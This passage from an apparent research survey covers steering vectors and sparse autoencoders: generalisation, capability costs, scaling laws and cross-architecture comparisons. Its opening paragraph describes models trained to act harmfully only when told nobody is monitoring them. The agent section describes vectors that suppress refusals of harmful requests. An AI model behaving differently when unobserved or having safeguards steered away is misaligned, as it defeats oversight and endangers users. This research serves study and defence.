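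Some evidence suggests that optimised steering vectors can generalise beyond the prompt they were trained on. *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes models trained to choose harmful options only when a scenario says that nobody is monitoring them. A vector optimised on one prompt that mentioned monitoring also induced the harmful behaviour on other prompts that mentioned it.

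Hewitt's experiments do not show how often later layers respond so nonlinearly to directions the model itself writes into the residual stream, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. One way to test the objection would be to check whether ordinary text ever produces activations close to those his vectors create. His practical advice holds either way, because testing a vector at one coefficient cannot guarantee what it will do at another or when combined with a second vector.

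### The cost to other abilities

In 2024, *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* warned that steering often makes models considerably worse at other tasks, and that many papers either underestimated this damage or did not measure it. Raj's experiment sets an explicit limit on the damage. It tests steering towards and away from seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which gives 56 cases.

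For each case, Raj chose the layer with the largest effect on the behaviour, then looked for the most effective coefficient that kept drops in score on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. If no coefficient met the limit, Raj left the model unsteered. Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions. The settings passed if they still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on all three tests.

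| Allowed loss | Cases with any steering | Cases that passed on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 of 24 (38%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 of 55 (73%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 of 56 (77%) |

On average, steering raised the probability of the intended answer by almost the same amount on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). At the 1-point limit, almost all the failures came from lost ability. That limit may be too strict for tests of this size, because Raj required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within it. If steering changed 4% of the results on a 1,500-question test, with as many gains as losses, accuracy would not change, but the lower end would be about a point below zero.

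Settings that Raj chose under the 3-point limit still lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by an average of 10 points and raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 6.6%. Raj used only 64 mathematics problems, so the drop in accuracy was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) found larger losses with Auto Steer, a Goodfire tool that turns a written request, such as "be funny", into changes to several SAE latents. They tried 14 such requests on 171 MMLU questions and asked the models to reason in writing before answering. A language model rated each reply's coherence and how well it followed the request, both on scales up to 5.

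| Model and method | Follows the request | Coherence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompting | 3.1 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Auto Steer | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73% |

Prompting did not reduce accuracy compared with asking the plain question. When Auto Steer made the 8B model more "educational", accuracy fell to 25%, no better than guessing among four options. Some of the drop came from broken replies, since the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model did not mark it properly.

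These losses are much larger than the MMLU losses in Izawa and colleagues' persona experiments, perhaps because the models here had to write out their reasoning before answering. Auto Steer sets the steering strength automatically, so we can't tell from this experiment whether weaker steering would have kept most of the effect with smaller losses.

### From multiple choice to full replies

Much of the evidence on reliability comes from questions where the model only has to choose between two answers. Raj also had the four models write full replies to 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. Raj then had a language model rate how strongly each reply showed the behaviour, from 0 to 4, without indicating which replies came from steered models.

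| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Only sycophancy responded as intended in both directions. Hallucination increased whichever way Raj steered, perhaps because any strong steering causes mistakes. Panickssery and colleagues had found that all seven of their behaviours changed as intended in written replies, but they tested only Llama 2 models. In Llama 3.1, some of Raj's steered replies didn't finish within the 4,096-token limit, so Raj had to exclude those prompts.

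Raj did not compare the judge's ratings with human ones. If the judge scored every reply too low by the same amount, that would barely affect the comparison, but if it labeled incoherent replies as hallucinations, that could produce the pattern in the last row. Subbiah and colleagues also used language models as judges. Earlier researchers had checked those scoring methods against human ratings, but one of the checks covered only three traits, none of them among the 36 writing preferences.

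The experiments also covered few models, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Tan's and Subbiah's teams each tested two, and Braun and colleagues tested one. The failure rates they found are therefore a poor guide to how often steering would fail in a current frontier model.

### From chat to agents

Pinto (2026), in *Present but Rescaled*, tested whether a steering vector from ordinary chat has the same effect when the model runs as an agent, which plans, calls tools and reads the results. The vector made refusal less likely. Each harmful request appeared once as a chat message and once in ReAct, a format in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. Pinto divided the vector's effect in the agent by its effect in chat to get a transfer ratio, T.

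T was 2.00 for Gemma 2 9B and 1.41 for Qwen2.5 7B, so the vector was better at preventing refusals in the agent than in chat. T was only 0.43 for Yi 1.5 9B, where the vector worked less well in the agent. Three other models had values too close to 1 to show a clear difference. In the three models Pinto checked, the vector did not fade in the agent's longer context. Its component in later layers was between 83% and 116% of its level in chat. The model's response to the vector changed as soon as the model read the ReAct formatting, before it received any tool results. In Qwen, projecting out the refusal direction instead of adding a vector worked about equally well in both settings.

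Pinto has since found that T depends on the coefficient, so the same model can appear more sensitive as an agent at one coefficient and less sensitive at another. A simple example shows why. Suppose the effect follows the same S-shaped curve in both settings, but reaches 50% at a coefficient of 10 in chat and 8 in the agent:

| Coefficient | Effect in chat | Effect in agent | T |
|---|---|---|---|
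| 8 | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| 10 | 50% | 88% | 1.8 |
| 14 | 98% | nearly 100% | 1.0 |

If the curves also differ in steepness, they can cross, and T then falls below 1 at some coefficients. Comparing the coefficients that produce half the full effect, as Pinto did in the measurements described earlier, avoids this problem.

Pinto could not predict how much that coefficient would change in a new model. A measurement that had ranked five model families perfectly implied that Gemma 3 12B would need a larger coefficient as an agent, but it needed a much smaller one. Anyone who steers an agent therefore has to test a range of coefficients in the agent itself.

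*How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) describes a steering vector that controls whether a model calls a tool. The researchers built it from one controlled set of requests, and it still worked with new tasks, interfaces and phrasings. They adjusted its strength for some of the new domains, but on an agent benchmark they used fixed multiples of the original vector.

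## Measurements as models and dictionaries grow

Most of the experiments described so far used models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, while frontier models are far larger. Researchers can scale up an SAE by enlarging its dictionary, training it on activations from a larger language model, or both, and they have measured the effects in some detail. They know much less about how steering changes with size.

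### Scaling laws for width, sparsity and compute

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a series of models that share GPT-4's design and training setup, including GPT-4 itself. They measured normalised error, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always guessing the average activation. An explained variance of 0.8 corresponds to an error of 0.2. For the best SAE at each compute budget on GPT-4, the error followed

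error = 0.09 + 0.056 C^(−0.084)

where C is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At a hundred-thousandth of that compute, the formula gives an error of 0.24. Ten times more compute shrinks the second term by only 18%, and halving it takes nearly 4,000 times more. The first term is a floor that extra compute does not lower.

The researchers doubted that this curve was the right way to choose a width, because a wider dictionary reaches a low error more easily even if its latents are no better. So they also trained SAEs of each width until the error stopped improving. On GPT-4, the number of tokens this took grew roughly as width to the power 0.65. A dictionary ten times as wide needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, and each token takes about ten times as much compute to process, so the total compute rises about 45-fold. This pattern cannot continue forever,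 because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

Letting more latents be active lowers the floor and makes extra width more useful. In a joint fit of width and sparsity, the floor is about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. The joint fit would reach the first formula's floor of 0.09 only with more active latents than the activations have dimensions. Because the two fits give different floors, the exact height is uncertain. Gao and colleagues suggest that the floor exists because activations contain something besides sparse features, such as unstructured noise.

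The same method worked on larger models in the GPT-4 series. With 32 active latents, though, these models needed wider dictionaries than smaller ones to reach the same error, and widening the dictionary reduced their error more slowly.

### What GPT-4 loses in reconstruction

The largest of these SAEs had 16 million latents and trained on 40 billion tokens. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. On the loss-recovered scale, where replacing the activations with zeros scores 0%, the same SAE scored 98.2%.

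Both figures can be true, as an example with invented losses shows. Suppose GPT-4's normal loss is 2, and replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12. Recovering 98.2% of the difference leaves a loss of 2.18. The increase of 0.18 is small compared with 10, but a language model's loss falls so slowly with added compute that lowering it by 0.18 could take many times more training.

Lost compute is the more informative measure for a large model, though it requires an estimate of how loss falls with compute and doesn't show which abilities get worse. The figure also covers only one layer, and replacing several layers at once would probably degrade the model more. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* estimates that a full map of a frontier model's concepts may require billions or trillions of features.

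### The error that wider dictionaries leave

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, investigated the variance that SAEs fail to explain. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, using SAEs with about 60 active latents, they fitted

unexplained share = 0.186 + 2.708 W^(−0.317)

where W is the width. The widest SAE they used had about a million latents, so the last two rows below are extrapolations.

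| Width | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|
| 16,384 | 31% |
| 131,072 | 25% |
| 1,048,576 | 22% |
| 16,777,216 | 20% |
| Unlimited | 19% |

To find out what the error contains, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the SAE's error from the original activation. They called the part this map predicted linear error and the rest nonlinear error. In this layer, nonlinear error stayed at about 12% of the variance at every width. Wider dictionaries reduced only the linear error, which probably includes features the SAE has not yet learned. If both trends continue, even an unlimited dictionary would leave about 6% of the variance as linear error and 12% as nonlinear error.

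Nonlinear error also seems harder to interpret. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each kind of error, the SAE for nonlinear error reconstructed its data less accurately and had less interpretable latents. Leaving out nonlinear error still damaged the model's predictions, roughly in proportion to the size of the error. A slower search for the best latents on each token barely reduced this error, but using SAE outputs from earlier layers reduced it more.

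Wide SAEs mostly did poorly on the same tokens as narrow ones, so a researcher whose SAE fails on a particular kind of text can't expect a wider one to fix the problem.

### Feature splitting

Lower error does not show how many new features a wider dictionary has found. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Bussmann and others found two kinds of new latent in wider SAEs. Some represented features that the smaller SAE had missed, while others were narrower versions of latents it already had, an example of feature splitting.

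A continuous feature can split indefinitely. Suppose a model represents some property as a circle, with every angle equally common, and the SAE can use only one latent at a time. Eight evenly spaced latents leave about 5% of the variance unexplained, 16 leave 1.3% and 32 leave 0.3%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so training can keep adding latents to this circle even though it is a single feature. The number of latents is therefore a poor estimate of the number of features.

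How often a feature occurs also affects whether an SAE learns it. According to Engels and colleagues, Templeton's team found that the frequency of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods in the training data predicted which ones their SAEs would learn. A wider dictionary can learn rarer concepts, but it also splits common ones into several features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) still list splitting as an open problem in *Gemma Scope 2* and ask whether Matryoshka SAEs help resolve it.

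### What more training data buys

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues trained four types of SAE for Pythia 160M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens. Reconstruction improved little after the first few million tokens. Interpretability, absorption and editing scores rose and fell without a consistent trend.

The early levelling-off in reconstruction is partly an effect of the loss-recovered scale. One ReLU SAE for Gemma 2 2B recovered 99.3% of the loss after 5 million tokens and 99.5% after 500 million. The unrecovered share was therefore about 40% larger after 5 million tokens (0.7%) than after 500 million (0.5%). This SAE also had roughly 1,300 to 1,400 latents active on each token, more than half the number of dimensions in the activations, which made good reconstruction relatively easy.

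More data had a clearer effect on whether the same latents reappeared. The researchers paired the latents of each SAE one-to-one with those of the 500-million-token SAE, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as reproduced if both methods chose the same partner and both directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The results for Gemma 2 2B were:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK: same partner | BatchTopK: reproduced | ReLU: same partner | ReLU: reproduced |
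|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

A latent often had a recognisable partner long before their directions were close. One weakly aligned pair matched a latent for medical topics with one for mathematics and code.

Two of the three example pairs in the paper have the same latent number in both SAEs, which suggests that the runs started from the same weights. Agreement could be lower between runs with different random seeds. The paper also says that the number of training steps was fixed and that each activation was used only once. These statements are hard to reconcile, so some of the improvement may come from longer training rather than more varied data.

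Selecting activations that were far apart gave more interpretable latents than random sampling in 79% of comparisons, but worsened reconstruction. A small dataset may be enough for a rough reconstruction, but supporting a claim about a particular latent requires more data and a check that the latent reappears.

### The cost of dictionaries for a whole model

An SAE's decoder has one entry for each combination of latent and dimension, and its encoder has the same number. Ignoring the small number of biases, the total is

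parameters = 2 × width × dimension

Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and a residual stream of 8,192 dimensions, so its SAEs would have these sizes:

| Width | Decoder, one layer | Whole SAE, one layer | One SAE for every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 134 million | 268 million | 21 billion |
| 262,144 | 2.1 billion | 4.3 billion | 344 billion |
| 16,777,216 | 137 billion | 275 billion | 22 trillion |

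With 262,144 latents per layer, the SAEs together have about five times as many parameters as the model. A dictionary with a billion latents, the low end of OpenAI's estimate, would need 16 trillion parameters for a single layer.

Google's Gemma Scope 2 is a large public collection covering Gemma 3 models with 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion, 12 billion and 27 billion parameters. For every layer, McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream, as well as transcoders for the feed-forward block. These SAEs have about 16,000 or 256,000 latents. The team trained SAEs with a million latents only on the residual stream, at four depths in each model.

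Google DeepMind (2025) reported storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters for Gemma Scope 2. The first Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, required storing about a fifth as much data. It used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, according to Google DeepMind (2024).

Tools that connect layers take even more resources to train. A cross-layer transcoder reads from every layer and predicts the output of each feed-forward block from latents at the same or earlier layers, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples its parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models. They made multi-layer training less demanding by starting from single-layer SAEs and splitting the weights over many processors.

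Some settings did carry over. Activation lengths varied by orders of magnitude between locations, so the team rescaled them to the same average size before training. It used one learning rate for every run, across a hundredfold range of model sizes. A shared learning rate can therefore work, though it may not have been the best choice for each model. Gao and colleagues found that the highest usable learning rate fell as dictionaries grew wider.

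### Does steering weaken in larger models?

Steering avoids most of these resource demands, since a vector for one layer of Llama 3.1 70B has only 8,192 entries. But two studies seem to disagree about how the effect of steering changes with model size.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, built difference-of-means vectors for refusal in chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They tested one layer at a time on multiple-choice questions and recorded the largest change in the share or probability of the target answer. They summarised the results as

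y = 0.081 + 2.4e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. The formula gives 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model, so almost all of the decline happens between the first two. Three adjustable numbers are enough to fit three such points exactly, which means that the close fit is no evidence for an exponential law. The formula also predicts an effect of about 2.5 for a model of almost no size, although a probability can't change by more than 1.

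*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested five Pythia models on 23 pairs of one-word answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia". It added a difference-of-means vector to prompts that called for one answer and measured the increase in the other's probability. The effect column below shows the average increase over the 23 pairs, using the best layer for each pair.

| Parameters | Steering effect | Predictor | Pairs with predictor above 0.1 |
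|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 0.011 | 0.055 | 5 |
| 410 million | 0.038 | 0.075 | 6 |
| 1 billion | 0.022 | 0.087 | 7 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.030 | 0.111 | 9 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.037 | 0.118 | 9 |

The effect had made its whole rise by 410 million parameters. In larger models it fell, then recovered to about the same level. Billa describes this as a 3.4-fold rise with a plateau between the two largest models. The plateau is clearer in the predictor.

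The predictor uses the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer into token scores, skipping the remaining layers. Billa measures how often the correct answer gets the highest score at each layer, then takes the best layer's result. A high value suggests that a vector for the concept will point towards the right word when the model computes its token scores.

Across concepts, this predictor had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the steering effect in each of five models. Part of the correlation comes from concepts for which both values are near zero. Among concepts with a predictor above 0.1, the correlation fell to 0.50 in Pythia 2.8B, but only to 0.84 in Llama 3.1 8B. Billa also uses 0.1 as the threshold for calling a concept "steerable", so the rise from five to nine reflects a change in the predictor rather than a count of successful steering. Still,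 measurements on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted which concepts could be steered in Llama 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.85. Researchers may therefore be able to screen concepts on a smaller model, then build the vectors on the larger one.

The model sizes in the two studies overlap only at about 7 billion parameters. Steering could become easier up to that size and harder beyond it, but three sizes in one study and five in the other are too few to establish this pattern.

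Both studies used a difference of means, so the type of vector cannot explain why their results differ. The steering strength might, because Ali and colleagues did not vary it and the larger Llama models may have needed a higher coefficient. The concepts also differed. Chat models learn to refuse through additional training, while Billa's models were completing simple statements. Steering refusal worked best about 40% of the way through the Llama models, whereas steering Billa's factual concepts in Gemma 2 2B worked only in late layers.

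Both studies also measured changes in probability, and the same change in log-odds moves a high probability less than one near 50%. If larger chat models were already more likely to refuse, steering that changed their log-odds by the same amount would appear weaker. A fair test would use several behaviours across one model family, tune the steering strength at each model size and report changes in log-odds.

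Other results are inconclusive. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) reports steering slopes that rise with model size in Llama 3.1 (0.68 at 8B, 0.72 at 70B) but fall in Qwen3 (0.55 at 14B, 0.49 at 32B). These figures deserve little weight because the 8B result is for layer 35 of a model with only 32 layers, and a caption elsewhere in the paper contains a reminder to replace dummy values. In the Auto Steer experiment described earlier, the 70B model followed steering requests slightly better than the 8B one. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the tool set the steering strength and the models came from different releases.

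### Models split over many processors

At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than many GPUs can hold, so engineers often split each weight matrix across several GPUs. Each GPU computes part of a layer's output, and the GPUs then add their parts. If one GPU produces (1, 0) and another produces (2, 3), the layer's output is (3, 3). A researcher who reads only the first GPU before this addition gets the wrong activation.

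After the GPUs add their outputs together, each has a complete copy of the residual stream, so reading one copy is enough. Steering, however, has to change every copy by the same amount. If eight GPUs each added the full steering vector before combining their outputs, the vector would be added eight times.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations this way from Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Software for running large models combines text from separate requests and cuts long documents into chunks to keep the GPUs busy, so the engineers had to record which document and position each activation came from. They also copied activations out of GPU memory in the background so the model could keep running.

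Each copy of the model ran on eight GPUs and processed 14,000 tokens per second. At that speed, collecting 3 billion tokens would take one copy about two and a half days, or ten copies about six hours. The compressed activations from a single layer took up about 33 terabytes.

Collecting activations from every layer would require much more storage. Desai and colleagues calculate that the activations for a 1,500-token reply from Llama 3.1 70B contain 1,500 × 8,192 × 80 numbers, or about 2 gigabytes for one type of activation. At that rate, 3 billion tokens would take nearly 4 petabytes before compression.

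### The largest models tested

In 2025, Goodfire trained two SAEs on DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, and released them publicly. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that steering failed when applied from the start of R1's reasoning and worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". Goodfire suggests that R1 treats this common opening as part of the prompt.

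R1 also responded unusually to strong steering. With some latents, steering too strongly made the model return to its original behaviour before its text became incoherent. Goodfire had not studied either effect systematically, so it is unclear whether they come from R1's size, its reasoning training or something else. Whatever the cause, settings that work on ordinary chat models may fail on a model like R1.

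Kimi K2 Thinking appears to be the largest model of published size on which anyone had publicly shown either method by late 2026. Goodfire trained an SAE on it and used the latents to steer its reasoning during generation. The model has about a trillion parameters, but the original Kimi K2 uses only 32 billion at a time, according to AIwire's *China’s Moonshot AI Releases Trillion Parameter Model Kimi K2* (2025). Both methods can therefore run on a model this large, but how well they work is unknown because Goodfire published examples without reconstruction scores, steering success rates or comparisons with prompting.

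Some closed models could be larger, but their developers do not publish their sizes. Billa describes a 2026 Anthropic study that found directions for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed the model's behaviour by steering with them.

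## Sparse autoencoders on different architectures

Researchers fit an SAE to the activations of one model, usually at one layer. A new model needs a new SAE even if its activations have the same dimension, because nothing in training makes separate models use the same directions. The training method needs only vectors, so it can run on almost any neural network. It is harder to find out whether the new SAE has learned the same concepts as the old one, and whether the chosen vectors hold the information that the new architecture relies on.

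### Matching latents between models

Within one model, researchers can compare two latents by their decoder directions, by the tokens that activate them or by their effects on the output. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* that the first two measures can disagree completely. Two latents can have the same decoder direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together.

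Feature splitting causes a milder disagreement. Suppose one SAE has a single latent for punctuation, and another SAE splits it into four, each accounting for a quarter of the original's squared activity. All five latents can have the same direction, but the activation similarity between the original and each of the four is √¼, or 0.5, by Suvorikova and colleagues' formula. Two SAEs can therefore both represent a concept fully even when their latents for it get only a middling similarity score.

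Decoder directions from two models are not directly comparable, so most studies match latents by their activations. They run the same text through both models, record how strongly each latent activates on each token, and pair each latent in the first model with the most strongly correlated latent in the second. This works directly only if both models divide text into the same tokens.

Even well-correlated pairs don't show that two dictionaries are arranged alike. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore added a second step. After pairing the latents, they used a method called SVCCA to test how well linear transformations could line up the two sets of decoder directions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement. For a baseline, they shuffled the pairs and measured again. These are their scores for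 groups of related latents in middle layers:

| Group of latents | Pythia 70M and 160M: paired | Shuffled | Gemma 1 2B and Gemma 2 2B: paired | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Calendar | 0.65 | 0.07 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Nature | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Countries | 0.72 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

Every result was statistically significant except the one for countries in Gemma. Comparing a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B with one of Gemma 2 9B gave 0.70 across all paired latents, against 0.009 for shuffled pairs. A stricter measure, which checks whether latents close together in one model are also close together in the other, gave 0.195. The two dictionaries had related arrangements, but the distances between their latents differed considerably.

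These scores describe a minority of latents because Lan and colleagues removed pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common, and pairs that shared a latent with another pair. This typically left about 20% of pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of Llama 3 with Llama 3.1. They also used at most 30,000 tokens per comparison, so a latent active on one token in 10,000 would appear about three times, too few for a reliable correlation. Their results support a shared core of concepts among related transformers, but most of each dictionary remains unmatched.

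### Training one dictionary on several models

Joint training avoids the matching step. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one dictionary on three image models: DINOv2, SigLIP and a classifier called ViT. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all three share one list of 6,144 latents. At each training step, the researchers choose one model at random, encode its activations, and use the resulting latent strengths z to rebuild the activations of all three:

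loss = ‖x₁ − D₁z‖ + ‖x₂ − D₂z‖ + ‖x₃ − D₃z‖

Here x₁ and D₁ are the first model's activation and decoder, and so on. A latent lowers all three terms only if it represents something that every model encodes for the same images.

More than 1,000 latents were active about equally often in all three models. To check whether they responded to the same things, the researchers also counted how often a latent was active in all three models on the same part of an image. For roughly the 100 most important latents, this happened in more than half of the cases where any given model activated them. These shared latents responded to features ranging from colours to dog faces. Others were active almost only for DINOv2, including some that were active along lines leading to a vanishing point.

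Thasarathan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.63 between a concept's importance and its number of joint activations, and they conclude that the most important concepts are also the most universal. Some of this correlation is automatic, because a latent that is active more often tends to score higher on both measures. The joint loss also rewards shared latents, so their large number is partly a result of how the dictionary was trained.

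They also compared the joint dictionary with ordinary SAEs trained on each model separately. Between 23% and 38% of the joint dictionary's latents had a counterpart in the ordinary SAEs with a cosine similarity above 0.5, while random directions had none. The unmatched latents may be shared concepts that ordinary SAEs miss, or compromises that fit no single model well. They may also reflect run-to-run variation, which training a second ordinary SAE on each model would help to measure. All three image models are vision transformers, so the experiment is better evidence about different training methods than about different architectures.

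Crosscoders, which learn one set of latents for two models, have the same bias towards shared concepts. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved some latents for each model and kept them from being used to reconstruct the other model's activations. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, which use different tokens, so they first had to align the activations by the text each covered. They trained the crosscoder on 100 million aligned pairs of activations from the models' middle layers.

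The Qwen partition contained a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and the Llama partition contained one for American exceptionalism. Changing each latent's strength altered the related views in its own model's output but had almost no effect on the other model. A second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and a Qwen-based DeepSeek model, turned up a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds, a difference the researchers had not expected. This comparison did cross architectures, because GPT-OSS-20B is a mixture-of-experts model and the DeepSeek model is not.

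A latent is "exclusive" to one model if the other has no direction that corresponds linearly to it. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may well still represent the Party's positions, but without a direction that corresponds linearly to Qwen's. Most of the latents in the exclusive partitions reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. When they trained the Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three random seeds, the Party latent appeared in all three runs and the American one in two. They recommend using the method to suggest differences that other tests can then confirm.

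### Comparing Mamba with transformers

Mamba is a harder test of universality because it has no attention. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Mamba 130M with Pythia 160M, a transformer with the same tokenizer, training data and residual-stream width. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on the residual stream after each layer of both models. For each Pythia latent, they searched all of Mamba's layers for the latent with the most similar activity over a million tokens.

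Even on a single model, two SAEs disagree to some extent. The researchers therefore measured how much agreement they lost when they changed only the SAE's random seed, when they changed the transformer's seed as well, and when they changed the architecture:

| Latents compared with those of Pythia 160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Second set of SAEs for the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs for a Pythia trained with another seed | 0.76 |
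| SAEs for Mamba 130M | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 beyond the effect of retraining the transformer. The true drop may be somewhat larger, because Mamba has 24 layers to Pythia's 12. Each latent therefore had twice as many possible matches in Mamba, and the best match tends to improve with more candidates. Individual neurons showed almost no similarity across the two architectures, which supports using SAEs for this kind of comparison. Matching latents also tended to appear at the same relative depth, for example in layer 6 of Pythia and around layer 12 of Mamba.

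The latents that matched best, with correlations close to 1, were usually active on a single word, prefix or punctuation mark, while latents for more complex themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Matches between single-token latents are weak evidence that two models have learned the same concepts, because Heap and colleagues found that SAEs also learn such latents from networks with random weights. Matches between complex latents are more informative, but their lower scores are harder to interpret, because two latents may respond to the same theme but differ in which examples activate them most. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with RWKV, another recurrent design, and reached the same conclusion.

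They also studied how Mamba completes repeated patterns. If a text contains "A B" and "A" appears again, the model should predict "B". In a transformer, one attention head records at each token which token came before it, and a second head uses that record to find what followed the earlier "A". Mamba does something similar without attention heads. A short-range operation in layer 17 combines neighbouring tokens, then stores "A" and "B" together in the model's state when it reaches the token after "B". Both architectures use a similar algorithm, but a researcher would have to look for it in different components and at a different position in the text.

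In *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) report much stronger agreement. They compared the middle layers of Mamba 130M and Pythia 70M on 10 million tokens from Wikipedia, and found that 99.98% of Mamba's latents were "aligned" with a Pythia latent. They counted two latents as aligned if both were active on more than 35% of the tokens on which at least one was active.

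An overlap of 0.35 is a low cut-off. If two latents are active equally often, it means that they share only 52% of their active tokens. The highest overlap for any latent was 0.41, or about 58% of active tokens. The researchers chose the cut-off from the range of scores they observed and did not measure how much overlap would occur by chance, which could be a lot. For example, a Pythia latent that was active on every token would have an overlap of 0.4 with any Mamba latent active on 40% of tokens, whatever either represented.

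The Pythia dictionary is also larger, with 32,768 latents to Mamba's 12,288. This gives each Mamba latent more chances of a good match, which could inflate the agreement. Mamba's dictionary also has fewer latents to separate concepts, which could make them more polysemantic.

The second problem affects Nagaraj and colleagues' main example of a difference between the models. One Mamba latent was active on web addresses, hyphens, foreign capitals and times in tables, while its closest Pythia latent responded only to line breaks after those times. The researchers suggest that Mamba has to combine unrelated formatting because its state is limited, but the cause might instead be that its SAE had fewer latents. They acknowledge this and present their explanation as a hypothesis. Testing it would require dictionaries of equal size, models of similar size and a chance baseline. The earlier comparison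 by Wang and colleagues met the first two conditions and is better evidence that the architectures share many concepts.

### What a residual-stream dictionary misses in a recurrent model

All these comparisons use the residual stream, but a recurrent model carries information between tokens in its state. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, applies sparse autoencoders to that state. The main test model is Qwen3.5 0.8B, which uses a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. At each token, every head in such a layer updates a matrix S:

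S_t = α(I − βkkᵀ)S_{t−1} + βkvᵀ

The factor α makes old information fade, the part in brackets weakens whatever the model had stored under the key k, and the last term stores the value v under that key. The number β controls the strength of the update.

Suppose the state is empty, α and β are both 1, the key is (1, 0) and the value is (3, 2). The new state is a matrix with rows (3, 2) and (0, 0). A later token reads the state by multiplying it by a query vector. The query (1, 0) returns (3, 2), while the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0). In the second case the layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so an SAE trained on the residual stream would miss the (3, 2) that the state still holds for later tokens.

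WriteSAE requires each latent's decoder entry to be an outer product of two vectors, like the model's own update kvᵀ, so that a latent can stand in for a single update. Each entry takes 256 numbers in this model. An ordinary SAE trained on the flattened state would need 16,384 numbers for each decoder direction, and each direction might blend the updates from several tokens.

To test this, Young replaced one of the model's updates with the matrix of the most active latent and let the model continue. The replacement counted as a success if it changed the next-token probabilities less than deleting the update did. For other architectures, Young adapted the decoder to the shape of their updates.

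| Model | Replacement better than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2 370M | 88.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 48% |
| RWKV-7 1.5B | 45.3% |

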